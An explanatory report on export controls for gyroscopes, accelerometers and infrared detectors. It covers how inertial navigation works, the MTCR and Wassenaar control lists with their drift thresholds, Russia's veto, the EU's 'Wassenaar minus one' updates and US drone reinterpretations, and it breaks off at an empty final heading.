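# Export controls on sensors and navigation components, and what they show about governing AI hardware

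## What are these sensors, and how does an export control work?

An export control is a law that bars people from sending certain goods, software or know-how out of a country without a government licence. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are harder to control than weapons. They include precise motion sensors and infrared detectors. A gyroscope that keeps an airliner on course could also keep a cruise missile on course, and a thermal camera that helps firefighters find people in smoke could help soldiers find targets. For decades governments have used licences to let airlines and fire brigades buy such parts while keeping the parts from missile programmes and hostile armies. How well this can work depends a good deal on the parts themselves.

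### How an inertial unit finds its position

Inertial navigation calculates a vehicle's position by tracking its motion from a known starting point, without any outside signal. It uses accelerometers, which measure acceleration along a line, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Three of each, set at right angles, make up an inertial measurement unit (IMU).

The simplest accelerometer is a small weight on a spring inside a case. When the case speeds up, the weight lags behind and the spring stretches, and the amount of stretch gives the acceleration. More accurate versions hold the weight still. In a common design, which the MTCR (2017) describes in its *Annex Handbook*, a sliver of fused quartz hangs on a hinge, an electromagnet pushes it back to the centre whenever it moves, and the current needed for the push is the measurement. (The MTCR is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an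 informal agreement to restrict exports of missiles, drones and their parts; the US government writes the handbook.)

A computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get distance. The result is correct only if the computer has the right direction for each accelerometer, which it gets from the gyroscopes. In most modern units, all six instruments are fixed rigidly to the vehicle. Typically 100 to 1,000 times a second, the computer updates the vehicle's orientation from the gyroscope readings, uses it to convert the measured acceleration into north, east and down components, and corrects for gravity. The correction is necessary because an accelerometer lying still on a table reads one g, from the table's upward push. In symbols, with R for orientation, a for the measured acceleration, g for gravity, v for velocity and p for position, dv/dt = Ra + g and dp/dt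 = v.

Every reading carries some error, and the repeated adding makes it grow. A constant accelerometer error ε produces a position error of ½εt², so that twice the time gives four times the error. Gyroscope errors do more damage. If a gyroscope drifts at a steady rate, the calculated orientation tilts a little further every second. The computer then corrects for gravity in slightly the wrong direction, and the leftover slice of gravity is indistinguishable from real sideways acceleration. Because the tilt itself keeps growing, the position error at first rises with the cube of time. (Over hours the curvature of the Earth slows this to something nearer a steady drift.)

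The tilts involved are tiny. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, takes a tilt of 0.05 degrees, which leaves a false acceleration of 0.0086 metres per second squared. By the formula above, that puts the position wrong by about 3.9 metres after 30 seconds and by some 1.5 kilometres after ten minutes. (Woodman prints 7.7 metres for the 30 seconds, apparently having dropped the one-half.)

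Woodman also measured the effect, using a 30-gram micromachined IMU made for recording human movement. Woodman left it motionless, took 500 one-minute recordings, and ran the navigation calculation on them. With perfect sensors the calculated position would not have moved, but after 60 seconds it was on average 153 metres from the start. The error in height averaged under 2 metres, which is the pattern a tilt produces, and removing the accelerometer noise from the data made almost no difference, so the gyroscopes were the cause. The device is nearly twenty years old and its successors do better, but the same mechanism affects any IMU, which is why missile designers and the people who write control lists focus so much on gyroscope drift. By contrast, the best "strategic-grade" systems have an error close to one nautical mile per month, according to *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with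 metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* (2026).

### Four kinds of gyroscope

Makers describe a gyroscope's accuracy mainly by two numbers. Bias stability, the usual measure of drift, is how far the reading wanders when the gyroscope isn't turning, in degrees per hour. Angle random walk is the error that builds up from random noise, in degrees per square root of an hour. A value of 0.2 means a typical error of 0.2 degrees after one hour and 0.28 after two.

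The oldest type is a fast-spinning wheel. The wheel's axis resists changing direction, so the case's rotation can be measured from the wheel's angle to the case, or from the force needed to keep the two aligned. Some designs float the wheel's housing in liquid or gas. A common "dry" type hangs the wheel on an extremely fine hinge and often spins it at more than 10,000 revolutions a minute. These instruments are expensive and delicate, and they take a few minutes to warm up. The best drift by less than 0.0001 degrees per hour, according to the *Inertial Navigation Primer* from VectorNav, which makes inertial units. Typical uses include missile guidance.

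A ring-laser gyroscope measures rotation with light instead of a spinning wheel. Two laser beams run in opposite directions around a closed path between mirrors, usually in a block of glass. If the block rotates, the beam travelling with the rotation has further to go than the beam travelling against it (the Sagnac effect), and the difference between the two beams' frequencies is proportional to the rate of rotation. Ring-laser gyroscopes are standard in airliners. Strabley's *Ring Laser Gyro Gives us a Half-Million Reasons to Cheer!* reports that the American manufacturer Honeywell has shipped 500,000 of a single model, for commercial and business aircraft and for military aircraft and land vehicles.

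Fibre-optic gyroscopes use the same effect in a coil of glass fibre, often several hundred metres long. The two beams emerge slightly out of step, and the brightness of the combined light shows by how much. A longer path should improve accuracy, though flaws in the fibre cancel much of the gain. Ships, aircraft, drones and oil drilling equipment use these gyroscopes. *Navigation-grade interferometric air-core antiresonant fibre optic gyroscope with enhanced thermal stability* (2024) describes an experimental version with hollow fibre that reached a bias stability of 0.0014 degrees per hour.

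Micromachined gyroscopes, often called MEMS gyroscopes, are small, thin pieces of silicon. A circuit keeps a tiny mass vibrating along one line. When the device turns, the mass also swings sideways, and the size of the swing gives the rate of turn. A device can have as few as three parts, so it is cheap to produce in volume. According to *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (Berkane, 2026), most robots and consumer products use this type, while high-end navigation systems use ring-laser or fibre-optic instruments.

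The table shows the typical gyroscope errors that VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?* gives for four commercial grades, and the types listed for each grade in the company's primer.

| Grade | Gyroscope drift (degrees per hour) | Usual types |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 100 | micromachined, fibre-optic |
| Industrial | 10 | micromachined, fibre-optic |
| Tactical | 1 | micromachined, fibre-optic, ring-laser |
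| Navigation | 0.01 | fibre-optic, ring-laser |

The Earth turns at 15 degrees per hour. A consumer gyroscope's error is too large for it to detect that rotation, but a navigation-grade gyroscope can measure it and so find north on its own.

These are one vendor's round figures, and the performance boundaries between types keep shifting. *Noise-resilient nanophotonic gyroscope with sub-prad phase resolution* (2026) reports a chip-scale optical device that meets the navigation-grade noise criterion in a laboratory. A gyroscope's type is therefore a poor guide to its performance, and the MTCR controls cover any gyroscope that performs well enough, however it works.

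### Receivers, autopilots and infrared detectors

A satellite receiver measures position directly by timing radio signals from several satellites in known orbits and calculating the position that fits their travel times. Its errors do not accumulate, but it updates only about 1 to 20 times a second, does not directly measure the vehicle's tilt, and fails under jamming. An IMU has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so most vehicles carry both and merge their data in software. This software is commonly a Kalman filter, which weighs a predicted position against each new measurement according to the expected error of each. The combination lets cheap gyroscopes do work that once needed expensive ones. According to the MTCR handbook, missiles that correct their course in flight by satellite, by the stars or by matching the terrain can use lower-quality instruments. The most accurate gyroscopes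 matter most where outside signals may fail or the flight is long.

An autopilot steers a vehicle by comparing its measured heading, height and tilt with the planned ones, calculating how far each rudder, fin or nozzle should move, and sending commands to the motors that move them. It corrects continuously for gusts and other disturbances. Crewed aircraft use the same components as missiles and drones.

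Infrared cameras form an image from the heat radiation that all objects give off. The lens focuses this radiation onto a focal plane array, a grid of detecting elements in which more elements mean a clearer picture. In a cooled detector, incoming infrared light produces an electrical signal directly. The detector's own warmth would create a similar signal, so a small refrigerator called a cryocooler chills the array to reduce that noise. Cooling makes the detector highly sensitive but adds to the camera's cost, size and power use.

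Uncooled detectors work at or near room temperature. They usually use microbolometers, tiny heat-sensitive patches whose electrical resistance changes as infrared radiation warms them. The *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, describes uncooled cameras as smaller and cheaper than cooled ones, but less sensitive. Their size and price made them the mass-market technology, which caused much of the difficulty in controlling them.

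### The parts of an export control

Export controls are built around a control list, the official list of items that may not be exported without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2026) covers dual-use items, while a separate Munitions List covers arms and parts designed specifically for military use. Much of the dual-use list copies texts that governments have agreed on in the MTCR and in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader agreement on arms and dual-use goods. Each entry has a code. In 7A002, the entry for gyroscopes, the 7 stands for navigation and aircraft electronics and the A for equipment. In other codes, B marks test and production machinery, D software, and E know-how.

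Many entries set a performance threshold, the measured value at which a product becomes controlled, instead of naming products. For gyroscopes, that value is mostly drift. A threshold is practical because an exporter can check it on paper. The MTCR handbook warns that gyroscopes above and below the threshold may look identical, and that only the calibration documents tell them apart.

Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination. Every entry lists its reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. Each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries, and the exporter needs a licence if that column is marked for the buyer's country. Entry 7A002 is controlled for all three reasons. An ordinary commercial satellite receiver is controlled only for anti-terrorism, which affects a handful of countries. Products that fall under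 US export law but match no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually don't need a licence.

An individual licence covers a particular buyer and shipment, while a general or bulk licence covers a whole class of trade. In its 2012 assessment, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that companies in the European Union could send infrared cameras to users in a group of friendly countries without individual licences if they reported the shipments afterwards.

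An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who the buyer is or what the item is for, even if the item is on no control list. Under the MTCR guidelines, it applies when the authorities inform an exporter that a product may be intended for a missile able to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose is supposed to notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A gyroscope that falls just short of the control list's performance threshold can therefore still need a licence if it is bound for such a missile, but only if the exporter or the authorities know about the intended use and tell the other.

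US export controls still apply after goods leave the United States. They cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in some cases transfers between parties within the same foreign country. They can also cover a foreign-made military product if it contains more than a minimal share of certain American parts.

Export controls also cover software and know-how, because a country that can make good gyroscopes doesn't need to import them. The MTCR guidelines call for design and production technology to get the same scrutiny as the equipment itself, so far as national law allows. The US list also covers the machines that wind the coils of fibre-optic gyroscopes and the instruments that test mirrors for ring lasers. The controls deliberately exempt published information, basic scientific research and mass-market software. A licence to export a device automatically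 covers the minimum know-how needed to install, run and repair it, but not the know-how to build it. Controls on software and know-how are harder to enforce than controls on hardware, since a program can be sent abroad over the internet.

### One order, from data sheet to decision

Suppose a company abroad that makes aerial mapping equipment orders six Honeywell GG1320AN ring-laser gyroscopes from an American supplier. Honeywell's *GG1320AN Digital Ring Laser Gyroscope* data sheet describes a unit 8.8 centimetres across that weighs 454 grams and can measure rotation of up to 900 degrees per second. Its typical bias stability is 0.0035 degrees per hour, and its typical angle random walk is 0.0035 degrees per square root of an hour.

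The exporter first checks the Munitions List, which covers the most sensitive military gyroscopes and applies stricter rules. If this model is not on it, the exporter checks entry 7A002, which has separate tests for gyroscopes that can follow fast rotation and those that cannot. At 900 degrees per second, this one counts as fast, and the entry covers a fast gyroscope if its drift is below 4 degrees per hour or its random walk is no more than 0.1. On the data sheet, the drift is more than a thousand times lower than its limit and the random walk nearly thirty times lower. The comparison is not exact, since the entry prescribes a three-minute test and the data sheet gives typical values, but with such margins the difference hardly matters. The drift is also far below 0.5 degrees per hour, the threshold below which gyroscopes usable in longer-range missiles and drones are also controlled for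 missile-technology reasons.

Honeywell labels related products similarly. Its *HG9900 Inertial Measurement Unit*, which contains ring-laser gyroscopes, typically falls under the neighbouring entry 7A003.d and generally requires an export licence. The same is true of its *HG1700 Inertial Measurement Unit*, which the company offers for weapons, ground survey, drones and mobile mapping.

The supplier then checks the destination. The columns for national security and missile technology mark nearly every country in the world, so the supplier almost certainly needs a licence. Some entries have exceptions for low-value shipments or for shipments to less sensitive countries, but this one has neither. The supplier applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the quantity and the intended use.

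Officials now have to judge the buyer. The MTCR guidelines list what they should consider:

- general concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- the capabilities and aims of the receiving country's missile and space programmes
- how much the item would help in developing a missile
- the stated end use and any assurances about it
- relevant treaties
- the risk that terrorists get hold of the item

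Gyroscopes belong to the less sensitive of the regime's two categories, so governments decide case by case and have some latitude. But if they conclude that the gyroscopes are meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the guidelines set a strong presumption of refusal. A government would probably approve the sale of six gyroscopes to a mapping firm with a traceable history of civilian work, but would probably refuse the same sale to a firm that shares an address with a rocket institute.

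If the gyroscopes could contribute to such a missile, approval also requires the buyer's government to promise that they will be used only for the stated purpose, and that nobody will modify, copy or pass them on without the exporting government's consent.

Export controls are much looser when the same instrument is part of a finished product. The MTCR text allows listed navigation equipment to be exported as part of a crewed aircraft, ship, land vehicle or satellite, or as spare parts in matching quantities. The US entry for IMUs excludes units that a member state's aviation authority has certified for civil aircraft. Without these exemptions, every airliner sale would need review under missile-technology controls. The exemptions also mean that many precise gyroscopes are in service around the world whose sale no official reviewed.

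Once the six licensed gyroscopes arrive, they will measure rotation as accurately in a missile as in a survey aircraft. The control then depends on the buyer's honesty and on whatever checks the exporting government can make from a distance.

People who work on AI governance look to this record because AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, have been under the same kind of control since 2022. Autonomous drones use these sensors to fly and find their targets.

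## Who agrees the control lists, and how well does the agreement hold?

The American entry for gyroscopes takes most of its numbers from the MTCR and Wassenaar lists, so a supplier in Germany or Japan would check the same order against the same figures. Without common lists, a buyer refused by one country could order from another. Western governments have kept such lists since 1950, always through informal committees and without a treaty.

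### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western trade with the Soviet bloc from 1950 until 31 March 1994. Its 17 members were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and twelve Western European states. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, CoCom had no charter, and its staff of about 30 worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Any member could veto a change to the lists or another member's sale of listed goods to a communist country. Members of the MTCR and Wassenaar cannot veto one another's sales.

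CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. In 1992 its members set up a forum with former adversaries to discuss easing the restrictions, and in April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology. Talks on a successor began that November. The members closed CoCom before agreeing on a successor, and each kept applying the old restrictions in the meantime.

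The United States and six other governments had already founded the MTCR in 1987 to restrict a type of weapon, whoever the buyer was. Its list has two categories. Category I covers complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages. The payload figure roughly matches the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Governments are supposed to presume strongly against exporting these items, whatever the buyer's purpose, and to approve exports only rarely. They may not export the factories that make them at all. Category II covers the rest of the list, including gyroscopes and most other dual-use parts and materials. Governments judge these exports case by case.

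The 500-kilogram payload threshold made less sense for chemical and biological weapons, because a dangerous quantity of an agent can weigh far less than a nuclear warhead. In January 1993 the MTCR's members extended the guidelines to systems that could deliver those weapons. Governments are therefore supposed to presume refusal when a gyroscope, or an unlisted missile, is meant for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Category II also covers complete drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, however little they carry.

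The Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed in December 1995 and in operation since 1996, took over CoCom's lists of munitions and industrial goods. Unlike CoCom, it has no named adversary, and Russia was among its 33 founders. Members promise to keep licensing systems for everything on two lists, one for arms and one for dual-use items, and to tell each other about certain transfers and refusals. The aim is to prevent build-ups of weapons that could destabilise a region.

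Wassenaar and the MTCR both decide by consensus. Wassenaar revises its lists every year. A government proposes a change, technical specialists from the member states work through the wording in an Experts Group, and the annual plenary, usually held in Vienna in December, adopts whatever every member accepts. Each government then has to write the change into its own law, which can take a long time. In December 2013 the plenary agreed controls on surveillance and intrusion software. The US Commerce Department did not propose a rule to apply them until May 2015, and in March 2016 the US government conceded that the members needed to renegotiate the text.

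Neither the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) nor the Wassenaar Arrangement employs inspectors or can penalise a member. Each country's officials decide on its export licences. Members of both bodies share information about the exports they refuse, but a refusal by one Wassenaar member does not oblige the others to refuse the same sale. Any member can block a change to the common list, but none can stop another from imposing wider controls at home or interpreting the agreed text more loosely.

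### Who belongs

The MTCR and Wassenaar are two of four such groups. The table shows the status of Russia and China in each, based on a 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Group | Founded | Subject | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | nuclear equipment, materials and technology | member | member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | goods usable for chemical and biological weapons | not a member | applied, stalled |
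| MTCR | 1987 | missiles, drones and their parts | member | applied, stalled |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | conventional arms and dual-use items | member | applied, stalled |

Wassenaar had 42 members in August 2026, according to the head of its secretariat (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). They include nearly all EU states, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico, and India joined after the December 2017 plenary. The MTCR had 35 partners in September 2025 (Congressional Research Service 2025, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*) and has hardly grown since the early 2000s (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau 2022, *Adapting the Missile Technology Control Regime for Current and Future Challenges*).

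China applied to join both in the 2000s. Existing members had doubts about its record of sensitive exports, the applications stalled, and China lost interest. China had promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR guidelines, but the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that it has exported Category I drones. The same reports name the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to neither group, as an exporter. An Emirati official told researchers in 2018 that the country needed no policy on such exports because it neither made nor exported such drones. China now has extensive export controls of its own, including on drone parts, and other countries have no say in what they cover.

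Russia's position is stranger, since many of its fellow members forbid most high-technology exports to it. The rules allow this because sanctions and export controls are separate instruments. Sanctions target a particular state or buyer, whereas export controls in the traditional sense apply to every recipient. Germany can therefore refuse a Russian order under sanctions law while still needing Russia's consent to add an item to the control list. The other members cannot easily remove Russia, because expulsion, like any other decision, requires consensus.

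### The Russian veto

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to stop additions to the lists. The chairs don't name objectors in their public statements, so the evidence comes from other participants and from researchers who follow the talks, but these sources agree. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. SIPRI calls the veto arguably the most significant problem the four groups face, and lists quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the subjects that members discussed at Wassenaar and then had to control by other means.

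Wassenaar members agreed changes to the control lists in both 2024 and 2025, so EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), which reproduces a law firm's commentary, goes too far in describing progress there as effectively stalled. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members, meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also deleted certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The 2025 statement contains nothing on quantum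 computers or on the equipment for making advanced chips.

The members, including Russia, still maintain the old lists together, but they cannot extend them to the technologies over which they are now competing. Any change requires every member's agreement. The effect on gyroscopes and infrared detectors is fairly mild, because their entries long predate 2022 and also cannot be removed without unanimous agreement.

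The next plenary, which will also mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026. No statement of its results had appeared by early that month.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

European governments first responded to the veto individually. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists for certain emerging technologies, which differ in wording and coverage, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Most dual-use goods move between EU countries without a licence, so a company could ship a machine from a state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. The Commission called this forum shopping and warned of an incoherent patchwork of rules.

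A single EU list would close the gap, but the Commission has no general power to create its own controls. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it amend the common list only to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groups or by ratifying treaties. Because Russia was blocking changes to the Wassenaar list, there seemed to be no new commitments to match.

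The Commission got round this by relying on the member states' commitments rather than on the Arrangement's list. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". On 8 September the Commission treated those commitments as sufficient under Article 17(1) and added the items, although the Arrangement had never adopted them. Lawyers call this method "Wassenaar minus one", as *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, explains. The legal basis is a little awkward, because Cyprus is an EU member but does not belong to Wassenaar, and one could argue that a commitment the Arrangement has not adopted is a commitment among Europeans only. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two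 months to object. The update appeared in the EU's official journal on 14 November 2025, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records, and took effect the next day.

The additions cover quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing circuits (the class that includes AI chips), high-temperature coatings, 3D printing machines and peptide synthesisers, according to *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a report in the trade journal WorldECR on a European Parliament briefing. Britain brought in similar entries on 16 December 2025.

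The Commission repeated the step in September 2026. This update adds equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip production, machines that clean single wafers, and further computing chips. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the Commission said it was adopting 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It did not name the MTCR, which suggests that the MTCR's partners changed little or nothing on their list in 2025. The EU's 2024 update had drawn on decisions from all four groups.

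These coalition lists have no secretariat and no founding document. Governments copy nearly the same text into their own laws and then treat each other's laws as equivalent. A 2024 US Commerce Department rule, for example, put new controls on quantum and chip-making technology but exempted shipments to countries with matching controls. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter summary, reports that a growing number of states adopted items during 2025 that had been proposed and discussed at Wassenaar. Much of the technical drafting therefore still happens at Wassenaar, even though it cannot adopt the items itself.

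### Large drones and the American reading of the MTCR

The European move added controls without one member's consent, while the United States has relaxed its own practice under the MTCR without its partners' consent.

The dispute is about drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft. It can carry well over 500 kilograms for well over 300 kilometres, so it falls into the MTCR's Category I, like a long-range ballistic missile, and governments are supposed to refuse exports by default. The MTCR doesn't cover crewed fighters at all, though they can carry far more. American manufacturers complained that the rule gave the market to foreign competitors.

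From 2017 the US government tried to persuade its partners to change the rule. In March 2018 it proposed that drones below a set maximum speed should count as Category II, with a definition of "cruise missile" to keep those weapons in Category I. It repeatedly revised the proposal to meet partners' objections but did not reach consensus. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat selected Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in Category II. The Biden administration kept that policy and issued its own revised interpretation of the MTCR in January 2025, according to The Washington Institute (2025), an American think tank.

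On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Reuters reported that the change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report in which an American official said the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

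None of this changed the MTCR's text. An MQ-9 still meets the definition of Category I, and no partner had a procedure for challenging the American interpretation.

It is hard to say whether the exception for drones makes the spread of weapons of mass destruction more likely. The original rule was based on the fear that a buyer could turn a large drone into a cruise missile, or learn from it how to build one. The Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down this danger, and that it is unclear whether any country has tried. Slow aircraft are also widely regarded as poorer delivery vehicles than fast ones, which was the reason for the limit of 800 kilometres per hour. The stronger objection is that the exception sets a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that it could help legitimise a later exception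 for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use those in ordinary war too.

Some American analysts would welcome that. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that supplying allies with faster and more lethal American missiles and drones is "part of the solution", and that the presumption of refusal needs more radical reform. This disagreement is about the MTCR's purpose, because a rule against spreading long-range missiles to anyone will hinder a government that wants its allies to have them.

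### Consensus or coalition

Molnár describes the Wassenaar lists as a public good, and their reach extends well beyond the members. Any government can download them free of charge, the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 countries outside the Arrangement, and the EU bases its common export control law on them. An exporter can therefore work with much the same definitions in dozens of countries. A smaller group can publish its list too, but outside governments have less reason to copy a list written with a rival in mind.

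Broad membership also helps make the lists legitimate. SIPRI reports that China has often argued at the United Nations that export controls infringe developing countries' right to share in science and technology, but has also used its own controls to retaliate against other governments. China's complaint is harder to sustain against a list that Russia, India, South Africa and Mexico have all accepted. India and Mexico were once sceptical, and SIPRI treats their later membership as a success for the groups. It warns that controls aimed at particular countries will erode that acceptance.

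Those who favour a smaller group argue that the aim of export controls has changed since the 1990s. Governments designed the present groups to keep weapons from dangerous buyers in general, and Russia could join them because it shared some of the other members' interests on that question. Holding back a rival great power's chip industry is a different aim, and no procedure will produce consensus on it when the rival, or its partner, has a vote. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein called for a modern successor to CoCom, as China-US Focus reported. Consensus was slow even before the veto, and SIPRI concedes that members can take a long time to agree additions.

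The European case suggests that a coalition can move faster than Wassenaar, though not as fast as its advocates might hope. Wassenaar began failing to adopt major proposals in 2022, but EU-wide controls on the blocked items took effect only in November 2025. Most of that time was spent deciding to act without Russia. Once the member states had made their commitments, the list became law in less than six months.

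How much a coalition loses by leaving countries out depends on who makes the goods. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of some of the machines that print advanced chips, so controlling them requires the cooperation of the Dutch government and hardly anyone else. The drawback is that pressure falls on that one government. The Netherlands cooperated with American restrictions on ASML's sales to China in 2019 and January 2023, and in October 2023 the United States extended controls on its own authority to two older generations of the company's machines. Where many countries can make a product, as with ordinary thermal cameras and small drones, controls by a coalition that leaves out other suppliers mostly shift the trade to those suppliers.

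A coalition also needs its largest member to take part. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut their contact with foreign governments. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would have the United States work with partner states so that they apply American restrictions to their own chip-making equipment. Some American observers expect such an effort to fail unless the US government starts negotiating again.

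*Multilateral export controls*, a 2024 paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues for both closer coordination among like-minded suppliers and more outreach to other countries. This is close to what already happens, and the division of labour looks sensible. The broad groups keep the mature lists, where a veto does little harm and wide application matters most, and coalitions take up new technologies that few countries can supply. The risk is that governments stop putting effort into the broad groups once the coalitions do what they want. SIPRI's analysts would instead reopen China's stalled applications, hoping to bring its controls closer to the common lists. That would put the largest outside supplier under the same rules, but it would also give it a veto.

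## How do the lists tell a missile gyroscope from an ordinary one?

The lists tell missile gyroscopes from ordinary ones mainly by the drift stated on the maker's data sheet. The MTCR and Wassenaar lists set different drift limits because they cover different weapons. The MTCR covers missiles and drones that fly at least 300 kilometres, so errors have many minutes to build up. Wassenaar covers conventional arms in general, including missiles that turn violently and fly for only a minute or two.

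### The MTCR's limits

The MTCR's limits are in its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), dated 14 March 2024. The EU's November 2025 update was still based on that edition, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The only change that partners agreed for the 2024 edition concerned a type of steel, so the navigation limits predate it.

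Navigation instruments make up Item 9, which is the source of the drift limit of 0.5 degrees per hour in the Honeywell example.

The test for accelerometers uses two numbers, bias and scale factor. The bias is what the instrument reads when nothing is accelerating it, and the scale factor is the ratio between a change in the true acceleration and the change in the reading. Item 9 covers an accelerometer if, over a year, its bias varies by less than 1,250 millionths of one g (micro-g) and its scale factor by less than 1,250 parts per million. Accelerometers made for use down oil wells are exempt.

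The lists control gyroscopes and accelerometers that work above 100 g regardless of accuracy, if the maker designed them for navigation or guidance. *Navigation Equipment*, a chapter from an older handbook to the MTCR list, explains that a warhead re-entering the atmosphere slows down so hard that ordinary instruments fail. This phase is short, so even an inaccurate instrument is useful if it survives. Guided artillery shells use the same instruments.

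An inertial measurement unit (IMU) counts as listed if it uses any listed gyroscope or accelerometer. Item 9 also covers "integrated navigation systems", which combine an IMU with outside sensors such as a satellite receiver, if they can locate a vehicle to within 200 metres. That figure is a circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle that contains half of the results.

Item 2 covers guidance sets, which work out where the vehicle is and send the steering commands. The limit is an accuracy of 3.33 per cent of the range, or a CEP of 10 kilometres at 300 kilometres. This is crude by modern standards, but guidance sets are in Category I, for which governments are supposed to presume refusal. Sets for crewed aircraft or shorter-range missiles may count as Category II if the exporter supplies end-use statements and the quantities are suitable. A navigation system that leaves the steering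 to another device is in Category II, even if it is forty or fifty times more accurate. According to the older handbook, governments may treat a complete flight instrument system as Category I if it reaches 3.33 per cent, which partly closes this gap.

The wording of each entry matters as much as the figure. A gyroscope that meets the figure is controlled if it is "usable in" a missile, which the annex defines as suitable for one, even if nobody adapted it. An integrated navigation system is controlled only if it was "designed or modified" for a missile. The MTCR therefore controls single sensors by their performance and most finished navigation systems by what their makers built them for. This difference matters for systems that include a satellite receiver.

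### The Wassenaar entries

The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (16 December 2025 edition) reproduces the Wassenaar text and marks which agreement each entry comes from. Entry 7A001 covers accelerometers, 7A002 covers gyroscopes, and 7A003 covers IMUs and complete inertial systems. The table compares their sensor limits with those of the MTCR.

| Instrument | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope measuring less than 500 degrees per second | drift below 0.5 degrees per hour | drift below 0.5 degrees per hour over a month, or random walk of 0.0035 or less |
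| Gyroscope measuring 500 degrees per second or more | drift below 0.5 degrees per hour | drift below 4 degrees per hour over three minutes, or random walk of 0.1 or less |
| Accelerometer working up to 15 g | bias and scale factor both better than 1,250 | either one better than 130 |
| Accelerometer working at 15 to 100 g | both better than 1,250 | both better than 1,250 |
| Either, above 100 g | any accuracy, if designed for navigation or guidance | any accuracy, though accelerometers for straight-line motion only if designed for navigation or guidance |

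Entry 7A003 covers an IMU that reaches one of these sensor limits on any axis. It also covers complete systems that keep their position accurately enough with no outside help. The limit is an error of 0.8 nautical miles per hour for aircraft, 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled for land vehicles, and one nautical mile in 24 hours for ships. Each kind of vehicle has its own aids, such as an altimeter, a wheel counter or a speed log, and according to the list the three figures can't be converted into one another.

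A further limit applies to the heading error of systems that find north by themselves. For slower-turning systems it is 0.07 degrees at the equator, and it rises in proportion to the secant of the latitude, reaching a tenth of a degree at 45 degrees north or south. The limit rises because these systems find north by sensing the horizontal part of the Earth's rotation, which shrinks towards the poles, so the same gyroscope gives a less accurate heading there.

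### Why the entries prescribe a test

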